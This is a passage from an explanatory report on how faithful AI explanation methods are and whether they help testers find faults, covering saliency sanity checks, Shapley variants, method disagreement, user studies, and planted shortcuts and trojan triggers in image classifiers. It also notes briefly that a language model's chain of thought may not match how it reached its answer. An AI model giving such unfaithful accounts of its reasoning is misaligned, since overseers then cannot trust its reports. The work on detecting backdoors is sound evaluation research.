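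Developers can also reduce harm without explaining a model's decisions. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) added two small models to an image classifier for skin lesions. The first uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate whether its diagnosis is wrong. If so, the second estimates whether the error is dangerous, meaning that it confuses a malignant lesion with a benign one. If the error is judged dangerous, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis in the other category. Dangerous errors fell by 34.1%, though nearly one lesion in ten was still placed in the wrong category. The 1,512 test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the test couldn't show whether the gain would hold if the classifier relied on a shortcut in that collection.

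### What outcome tests miss

An outcome test finds only the failures that someone thought to measure. Buolamwini and Gebru had to assemble a new set of photographs because the existing ones contained too few darker-skinned women, and Obermeyer and colleagues had to think to compare scores with illness instead of cost. In both cases the average accuracy looked acceptable. An explanation can sometimes reveal a problem that nobody suspected, as the heat map did when it highlighted the photograph's tag.

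Rare failures also need very large samples. If a system fails at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hypothetical hospital network might use a system on 50,000 scans a year.

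| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

Ruling out a rate of more than one failure a year with 95% confidence would take three years' worth of scans without a failure. The evidence for small groups of patients is much weaker. If 2% of patients have a rare condition, a test on 1,000 typical patients includes about 20 of them, and even if the network makes no errors on those 20, the same calculation only rules out a failure rate above about 14% in that group. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones, so it can't rule out that the network relies on a shortcut that stops working at another hospital.

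A person can read Rudin's three rules and know what they will predict for every combination of age, sex and criminal record, including combinations that never came up in testing. Checking whether those predictions are right still requires outcome data, because reading the rules, like reading an explanation, doesn't give a failure rate.

Those data may arrive late or not at all. A bank that approves five-year loans with a new model in 2026 won't know how all of them turned out until 2031, and it will never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can track early missed payments, but a proxy can mislead, as cost did when it was used to measure medical need. Actual outcomes can also mislead if people's actions have changed them, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. A bank with a readable credit model can at least inspect its rules while it waits.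 A hospital with a black-box image classifier can inspect only post-hoc explanations, which don't help unless they match what the classifier does.

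## How explanations can hide a fault

Researchers can test whether a heat map matches a classifier by destroying what the classifier has learned and drawing the map again. The new diagnoses are worthless, so if the map still looks the same, it can't have been showing how the classifier reached its original diagnoses. Since 2018, researchers have used this test and others to measure how faithful explanations are to the models they describe, and the results give organisations good reason not to treat an explanation as proof of how a model works.

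### Heat maps that barely change

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reset the weights of image classifiers to random values one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step they redrew the saliency map and measured how closely it matched the original.

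| Method | What it does | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the gradients at a late layer of the network | Changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the pixel values, or by their difference from a blank image | Changes numerically, but the object's outline remains visible |
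| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Discard negative gradients on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |

The maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model or training data. Such maps can be convincing because a person who sees the outline of a bird lit up assumes that the network relied on the bird. But the outline is in the photograph whatever the network does.

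After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of the model's layers, the bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map, but the values showing whether each pixel counted for or against the answer no longer correlated with the original ones. A reviewer who judged the map by eye would probably have missed the difference.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that labels and images were unrelated, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stays the same after the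 shuffling does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

Later work has made it less certain which methods pass the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that combined several objects, and compared a network trained to name one object with one trained to name another and with a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the random network's maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights, but the results also depend on how researchers generate those weights. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published list of good and bad methods, and would have to run the test on its own classifier and images.

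Papers that introduce new methods now sometimes report the test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each present a method whose maps change substantially when the weights are random. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and a method that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula involving the weights would also pass.

Stricter tests need more information than most organisations have. One method removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and checks how much accuracy falls, but an organisation can't retrain a supplier's model. Other benchmarks use artificial data, where researchers already know which inputs matter. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in controlled settings, notes that nobody can compute exact Shapley values for large images and networks, and that several methods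 with mathematical guarantees fail to meet those guarantees in practice.

### Small changes, different reasons

An explanation may also be unstable, meaning that it changes a great deal when the input changes slightly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which found that methods that alter the inputs, such as LIME, are more prone to this than gradient-based methods. If explanations are unstable, two nearly identical loan applicants could receive different reasons for the same refusal.

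LIME can give different explanations for the same applicant because it chooses its altered copies of the applicant's data at random. Researchers who compared LIME with other methods in 2022 used 3,000 copies for each case, after checking that more made no significant difference. Pathak is therefore too pessimistic in saying that the problem is built into the method and that nobody can patch it. The danger is greater for a firm that runs LIME once with too few copies and files the result.

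More computation doesn't fix every kind of instability. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data about 442 diabetes patients to predict the disease's progression over a year. The model used only three of the ten inputs: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The researchers then calculated Shapley values with a method that estimates the expected prediction from the patients who exactly match the known inputs.

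Now add a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients share exactly the same value on any input. Once a single input is known, the only matching patient is the one whose prediction needs explaining. The expected prediction jumps at once from the average to that patient's own prediction $f(x)$, and whichever input comes first in the ordering gets the whole difference. Each of the ten inputs comes first in a tenth of the orderings, so each gets

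$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\text{average prediction}}{10}$$

If the model predicts 50 points above the average, all ten inputs get 5 points each, including the seven that the model ignores. Counting near matches as well as exact ones avoids this result, but the shares then depend on how near a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that. This is an extreme case, and most software calculates Shapley values differently, but it shows that the shares can add up exactly, as Shapley values always do, while giving no information about the model.

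### How often methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who regularly used explanation methods for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly looked at the five to ten inputs with the largest shares, and counted it as a disagreement if two methods gave different top inputs, put them in a different order, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score.

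To measure this, Krishna and colleagues defined the feature agreement of explanations $A$ and $B$ as the fraction of their top $k$ inputs that they have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter, because an input counts only if it is also in the same position in both lists. The invented lender's two refusal letters came from the same method with different comparison groups. They share three of their four reasons, so their feature agreement is 75%. Only one reason, recent applications for credit, is in the same position in both letters, so their rank agreement is 25%.

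The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, text and images. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk ratings from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked some defendants' inputs in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher. That means little, because two random lists of five inputs out of seven have about 71% in common on average.

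Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. In most comparisons, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces the methods scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when they scored whole regions such as an object. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is almost none.

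Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Suppose a model adds 4 risk points for each missed payment and 1 for each recent credit application. One applicant has one missed payment and six applications, while the average applicant has one missed payment and two applications.

| Method | Missed payments | Recent applications | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
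| Gradient | 4 | 1 | How much would one more add? |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 6 | How many of this applicant's points come from it? |
| SHAP | 0 | 4 | How much does it explain of the gap to the average applicant? |

All three rows are exactly right, but someone who assumes that they answer the same question will think they conflict over whether missed payments matter most or not at all. Krishna and colleagues' results partly fit the idea that methods disagree because they answer different questions. Plain gradients agreed strongly with a smoothed version of themselves, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Krishna and colleagues also suspect that some methods approximate complex models badly and so give different wrong answers. They found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for simpler models.

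### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, but gradient × input only 7%. Of the reasons they gave, a third concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, a third were that the explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

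One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. The study can't show whether that explanation was right. But people who rely on their favorite method, or on the explanation that looks most sensible, may never follow up on a warning like this.

Of 19 participants who described their daily work, 14 had met such conflicts between explanations. Seven of the 14 settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to settle them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the finding agrees with the 2020 interviews in which organisations judged explanations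 by experts' intuition.

### The postcode and the group

Even two versions of the same method can give different answers about whether a model discriminates. Suppose a lender's model scores risk using only an applicant's postcode area, giving a score of 1 for area 1 and 0 for area 0. In the lender's data, half of the applicants are from area 1 and all belong to group 1, while the other half are from area 0 and all belong to group 0. One applicant is from area 1 and belongs to group 1. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an abstract form of this example.

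Calculating a Shapley value requires an expected score for each set of known inputs, and there are two common ways to fill in the unknown inputs. Marginal Shapley values draw them from all applicants, while conditional Shapley values draw them only from applicants who match the known inputs.

| Known inputs | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
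| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Group | 1/2 | 1 |
| Postcode and group | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the group alone is known. The marginal calculation keeps the group at 1 and draws a postcode from everyone, so half of the draws have postcode 1 and the expected score is 1/2. The other draws combine group 1 with postcode 0, which matches no one in the data. The conditional calculation draws only from people in group 1, who all have postcode 1, so the expected score is 1.

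Averaged over the two possible orders, the marginal shares are

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12$$

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

The conditional shares are

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

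Both pairs add up to the same 1/2, the gap between this applicant's score and the average.

The marginal shares correctly show a fairness reviewer that the model doesn't use group membership, and they show an engineer which input to change. But the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups alike, when everyone in group 1 gets the worst possible score and everyone in group 0 gets the best.

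The conditional shares would show the reviewer that group membership is linked to the score. They could also mislead, since Sundararajan and Najmi point out that someone may wrongly believe a model uses an input because it gets a share. The reviewer also can't tell from the shares what to repair, because a model that used only the group would give the same scores on this data, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows that two models that behave identically on the data always get identical conditional shares. To calculate these shares, the lender also needs data on group membership, which it may not have.

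Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate, which is about whether an input the model doesn't use should get credit for its links to other inputs. Janzing and colleagues favour marginal values because these show what happens when someone changes an input to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to such methods, reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, because marginal values test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) is more critical of Shapley values in general, and gives an example in which an input gets a positive share although it is never needed to keep or change the prediction.

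Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. In one test they trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, and reset each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with those that had the largest shares. Predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the inputs by marginal values than by conditional ones. This result was almost certain in advance because the model was linear, and in a linear model, resetting an input to its average moves the score by exactly that input's marginal share. But the test does illustrate that marginal values are good for predicting how the model will respond to a change.

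Conditional values did better when the aim was to learn about the world. In simulated data on how cancer cells respond to drugs, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, and conditional values ranked more of those 40 near the top. In health data on 25,535 people, conditional values gave body mass index a share of the prediction in a model of the risk of death, even though the model didn't use it. Chen and colleagues say that lenders and others could use this to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out. They admit that simpler tests would also work, such as checking which inputs correlate with that characteristic.

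In the postcode example, the average score is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, so a simple comparison of the averages reveals the problem without any explanation tool. The explanation is useful afterwards, because the marginal shares show that the postcode is the cause.

Marginal Shapley values are the version that gives the group a zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that they are much simpler to estimate than conditional values. A bank that uses common software may therefore produce a chart with a zero for a protected characteristic without anyone having decided what the chart should measure.

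### How the risk stays hidden

An inaccurate or ambiguous explanation does the most damage when an organisation bases a decision on it. This could happen in at least four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A team may choose the explanation that suits it. One of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen two explanations of the same prediction by the same model. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and in the other it counted towards granting it. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the explanation that made sense, but not with the other. If the model really did treat bankruptcy as a good sign, choosing the sensible explanation would hide the fault.

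In the studies, people chose explanations by intuition and habit. None of the studies documents a firm choosing an explanation to hide a fault it knew about, but firms have an incentive to do so, particularly where the law accepts several explanations of the same refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that people can also build models that yield misleading explanations.

A committee may also approve a model because an explanation comes with it. How much an explanation should reassure the committee depends on how often a faulty model would produce one that looks normal. Suppose 20% of models rely on a shortcut, and a good tool produces an odd-looking explanation for 70% of those models and for 10% of sound ones. The probability that a model with a normal-looking explanation still relies on a shortcut is

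$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.9}\approx0.08$$

The explanation has cut the risk from 20% to 8%, which is useful but not enough to justify skipping other tests. If the committee instead sees a saliency map that looks the same whatever the network has learned, the risk stays at 20%, but the committee becomes more confident for no good reason. The same applies to a chain of thought that has little connection with how a language model reached its answer.

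In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that many explanation methods can reveal defects but can't guarantee that there are none, and that it remains unclear when an explanation is good enough. They don't support this argument with measurements. The insurance supervisors suggested that a firm could use a complex model if it also uses SHAP or LIME, so approval could come to depend on having a tool. This doesn't show that any faulty model was approved that way.

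A firm can explain every decision accurately and still miss a fault in the system as a whole. If the lender with the postcode model sent 1,000 letters that gave the postcode as the reason for refusal, every letter would be true, but none would show that all 1,000 people belonged to the same group. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had this kind of fault, which researchers found by comparing groups of patients.

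Pathak's fraud detection case is the most direct account of this problem in a working system, but it is weak evidence. The firm couldn't explain 23% of decisions well enough overall, or 62% in the highest-risk category, and nobody had been measuring either figure. Pathak treats the 23% as a failed audit, although it was below his own limit of 25%. A decision with a poor explanation may also still be correct. The case suggests that explaining single decisions can leave a gap in oversight, but not that the gap hid any harm.

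Finally, explanation may take up time that staff would otherwise spend on testing. In criticizing the field, Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave shallow and inadequate explanations. The review does not show that work on these systems reduced testing.

No study seems to have compared the hours firms spend explaining their AI systems with the hours they spend testing them. In the 2024 UK survey, most financial firms using AI monitored its accuracy, so explanation had not replaced measurement. It could still have displaced more demanding work that the survey didn't cover, such as tests on new groups of customers.

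### Cross-checking explanations

Defenders of explanation tools reply that organisations can manage these limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the methods each have advantages and disadvantages and can be combined, so a reviewer can use several and investigate where their results differ. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and other checks, not as proof.

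Whether cross-checking helps depends on what the organisation does when the methods disagree. The table reuses the invented figures from the approval committee example, where a method gives an odd-looking explanation for 70% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. It shows what happens with four such methods, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Faulty models investigated | Sound models investigated |
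|---|---|---|
| Use one method | 70% | 10% |
| Use four, and investigate if any explanation looks odd | 99% | 34% |
| Use four, and investigate only if all of them look odd | 24% | 0.01% |

If a team runs four explanation methods and shows the committee only the most sensible-looking result, the committee will see signs of a fault only when all four methods reveal it. The team would catch far fewer faults than one using a single method, even though its report could truthfully mention four. Cross-checking therefore improves safety only if the organisation decides in advance to investigate disagreements between the methods and has enough staff to handle more false alarms.

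Using several real methods together would also help less than the table suggests, because their mistakes aren't independent. Two gradient methods, for example, may share a weakness. A firm that scores its explanations by how closely SHAP and LIME agree has a reason to stop looking for methods that disagree with them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This could help if it makes the models easier to approximate. But it could also remove a useful warning, because the methods may agree and still all miss the same shortcut.

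Cross-checking works best when the reviewer knows what each method measures. In the postcode example, a marginal share of 0 for the group and a conditional share of 1/4 together show that the model doesn't use group membership directly but that its scores depend on something linked to it. Neither share would show this alone, and the two could look contradictory to someone who didn't know what each measures. The reviewer can then compare the groups' scores to find out how serious the problem is.

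The best way to check an explanation is often to experiment on the model, because the result doesn't depend on which explanation method is right. Pasting the source tag onto the picture of a Ferrari is one such experiment.

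## Whether testers find unknown faults with explanations

Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari is a good test for someone who already suspects that the model relies on the tag. Before release, a tester usually has a model that scores well and no reason to suspect it, so the explanation would have to prompt the tester to check the tag. Published successes show that this can happen, but not how often. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, write that interpretability tools have identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases, despite all the research on them.

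Researchers can measure the success rate by planting a fault themselves, usually in four steps:

1. They alter the training data so that a model learns a shortcut, for example by adding a hospital's tag to every X-ray in one class.
2. They confirm that the model depends on the shortcut, and train a sound model for comparison.
3. They show people the explanations, or compare the explanations automatically with what a correct one would show.
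4. They count how often the explanations reveal the fault, and how often they cast suspicion on the sound model.

### Results by type of fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested feature attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four kinds of fault in image classifiers. To give a network a shortcut for telling birds from dogs, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals.

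They also asked 54 people to act as quality assurance testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's answer and a saliency map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Planted fault | What the maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Background that gives away the animal | The background stood out | Doubted the model, but some still recommended it |
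| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | Much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its answers |
| Random weights in the last layer | With some methods, much the same as before | Rejected the model because of its answers |
| Pictures unlike the training data | Often much the same as from a model trained on such pictures | Rejected the model because of its answers |

For three of the four faults, a list of the model's wrong answers would have served the testers about as well as the maps. The maps mattered more for the shortcut, where the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. But every tester saw a map, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without one. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may rely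 less on a model's answers when they know the subject less well than they know dogs.

This shortcut was unusually easy to find, since every picture contained it and any map could reveal it.

### Why it matters what the tester suspects

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts that appeared in only one class (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees, as well as photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone maturity, the shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of children who had not yet reached puberty.

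To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added the tag to images that the model had put in other classes and measured

$$P(\text{model predicts the tagged class after the tag is added})$$

They counted a model as faulty if this was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation tool, each of which needs the tester to supply something:

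| Tool | How it works | What the tester needs to find the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Highlights the pixels behind an answer | An image with the tag, explained for the class that the tag gives away |
| Concept activation | Measures how strongly a concept that the tester chooses pushes the model towards a class | A collection of images with the tag |
| Training example ranking | Lists the training images that most influenced an answer | An image with the tag |

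When the researchers supplied these things, feature attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were much worse at detecting the blur. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the saliency maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 against a map that highlighted only the tag, and 0.13 to 0.35 in the equivalent test for the blur.

None of the tools reliably revealed the fault to testers who didn't already suspect it. A saliency map can highlight only what is in the image, so on an X-ray without the tag, it highlights something else even if the model relies heavily on tags. The concept tool can show that the model relies on tags only if someone thinks to test for them.

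A tester with no suspicion may still come across a tagged image by luck. If a share $q$ of the images contains the shortcut, the chance of at least one among $m$ randomly chosen images is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

| Share of images with the shortcut | Chance among 10 images | Chance among 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The source tag that the horse classifier relied on was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked at ten of their heat maps would probably have seen it. Someone who looked at a hundred heat maps would probably miss a mark that appeared on one image in a thousand.

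The results for untagged images are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. With three of the four attribution methods, maps from the faulty and the sound model had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. So the maps did differ, but a tester with only one model doesn't know what a sound model's maps would look like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper, is more hopeful and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A map may contain traces of the fault that software could detect but a person would not recognise.

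The maps also gave false alarms. On tagged images, the similarity between sound models' maps and the map that a faulty model should produce ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Guided backpropagation, whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector, highlighted the tag best in faulty models, but also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it.

### What testers did with and without a warning

For the same study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw only the model's answers, a control that the 2020 experiment lacked. This table shows participants' median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale. SmoothGrad is a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

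| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no tool was effective for people who had not been warned. That is slightly too harsh, because SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, while people who saw only the answers rated both models the same. But a rating of 3 means the tester is undecided, and a company with a deadline would probably release the model. Training example ranking made people just as doubtful about the sound model, so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

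Only people who had both a warning and the concept tool clearly disfavored the faulty model. People who received the warning but saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

### Data scientists and their charts

Banks and insurers mostly apply explanation tools to tables of data, where a tester can see the name of every input. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether this makes faults easier to find. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted several of these problems in 1994 US census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

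Eleven other data scientists each received the data, a model, an explanation tool and a printed tutorial. Six used an additive model that people can read, and five used SHAP charts of a gradient boosting model.

| Planted problem | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs that both record education | 3 of 11 |
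| Weekly working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |

The testers found the problems in 11 of a possible 44 cases, or a quarter, even though the researchers had asked each of them about the inputs that contained the problems. They did better on two broader questions. Ten of the 11 testers recognised that changes since 1994 could affect the model, though they could have worked this out without a chart. Eight suggested improvements after studying explanations of 20 wrong predictions.

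In the invented example of 100 faults, people noticed half of those that the explanations revealed, and the organisation repaired 12. If people noticed only a quarter, it would repair 6. Eleven people are too few to give a reliable rate, but these eleven were professionals who had a tutorial and a question that directed them to the right input, so testers without that help might notice even fewer faults.

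Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists to see how common these difficulties were. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted a tool because it produced visualisations and was publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations into nonsense. Experienced data scientists did this less. Participants overtrusted the additive model as well as SHAP, so choosing a model that people can read doesn't solve the problem by itself.

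Simpler checks could have exposed some of these problems. A count of people at each age would probably have shown too many 38-year-olds, and a list of employer types would have shown the three names for federal employees. The study had no group that worked without an explanation tool, so it can't show whether the data scientists would have thought of these checks themselves.

A more recent experiment suggests that some of the difficulty lies in reading explanations, even accurate ones. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of measurements over time. A heat map was meant to show which part of the series determined the answer, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighted area was correct, from 55% to 100%. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then predicted 20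 more without it.

People predicted the AI's answers less accurately when the heat map was only 70% or 55% correct. But even when it was fully correct, only some of them scored well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. A tester who misidentifies the pattern behind a model's answers may also fail to notice that the pattern is a shortcut, though this study did not ask people to look for faults.

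### Hidden triggers in image networks

In a 2023 experiment, Casper and colleagues trained an image network with 1,000 classes to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. Researchers call such a planted association a trojan, and a normal test set may not contain its trigger at all. Four of the 12 triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that could make it answer "cicada". For each patch or style, the researchers altered only one training image in 3,000.

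They first gave 16 saliency methods images that contained a patch, and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most of the methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector. This result is worse than the one Adebayo and colleagues found for the hospital tag, though it isn't clear why, because the studies used different networks and measures. A tester can't assume that a saliency map will reveal a patch, even when the image contains it.

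Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that don't require an image containing the trigger. These methods create new pictures and adjust them until the network strongly favours a chosen class. If the pictures for "cicada" look like forks, the tester may suspect that a fork is the trigger. For each method, 100 people saw the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

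The best method led people to the correct trigger 49% of the time, according to a follow-up report, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Some of those people would have guessed correctly. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share $k$ who did recognise it satisfies

$$k+\frac{1-k}{8}=0.49\quad\Rightarrow\quad k\approx0.42$$

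There was no convincing evidence that the worst methods worked, and none of the nine worked for the style triggers. People did best overall when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

Real testing would be harder. The researchers applied each method to the class they knew was affected, while an auditor without a lead would have to examine pictures for all 1,000 classes and would have no list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which may make trojans much easier to find than natural faults.

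The 2024 competition produced a new record on the same test and also asked entrants to identify four secret triggers by any method. The triggers were ordinary objects, and entrants knew which classes the triggers affected. Together, the five entries got 15 of 20 answers right. Two entries identified all four triggers, and both compared the faulty network with a clean one. One, for example, looked for words to which the faulty network responded more strongly than the clean one did.

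Comparison with a clean network shows the tester how a sound model behaves, which the hospital tag experiment did not. An organisation can try this if it has adapted a public model or updated an older one. But if both versions learned from the same hospital's X-rays, both may rely on the same tag, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### Confirming a suspicion or raising one

None of these experiments compared explanation tools with ordinary error analysis over the same number of hours. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues gave their control group the model's answers but no instructions to sort its mistakes, and Casper and colleagues compared their tools with guessing. The experiments therefore can't show how many faults the tools find that ordinary testing would miss. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which saliency maps helped people with image tasks no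 more than similar training images did. This suggests that explanation tools may not outperform a simple alternative, although the people in that study weren't looking for planted faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests may not carry over to real use.

Error analysis might reveal some of the trojans. To plant the fork trojan, the researchers relabelled about one training image in 1,500, and the network then mistook about 31% of test images with a fork for cicadas. As a rough estimate, if forks are equally common in 50,000 new pictures, about 33 will contain one, and the network will label about ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked through the pictures wrongly labelled as cicadas might well notice the forks. But ordinary pictures don't contain the smiley patch, so that trojan would cause no errors to analyse,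 and a tool that creates pictures could find it when error analysis can't.

In these experiments, explanations help most when the tester already suspects a particular shortcut. The tester has the least need for them in that case, because adding or removing the shortcut is a more reliable test. Saliency maps are more useful for shortcuts that are difficult to edit, such as a patient's position in an X-ray.

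The tools seem to help most when a tester knows that something is wrong but not what. The competition entrants were in this position, and so were the researchers whose COVID-19 models did badly on outside images. A tester with no such clue would probably do better to list likely shortcuts, such as tags, borders, scanner marks and ID numbers, and test for each one directly.

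## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

In the main experiments with clinicians and members of the public, explanations did little to help people catch wrong outputs, and some made them worse at it. Laws on human oversight assume that people are better at deciding whether to accept an output if they can interpret it. A doctor who sees an AI diagnosis beside an X-ray can only accept or overrule it, and has no time to test whether the model relies on hospital tags or scanner marks.

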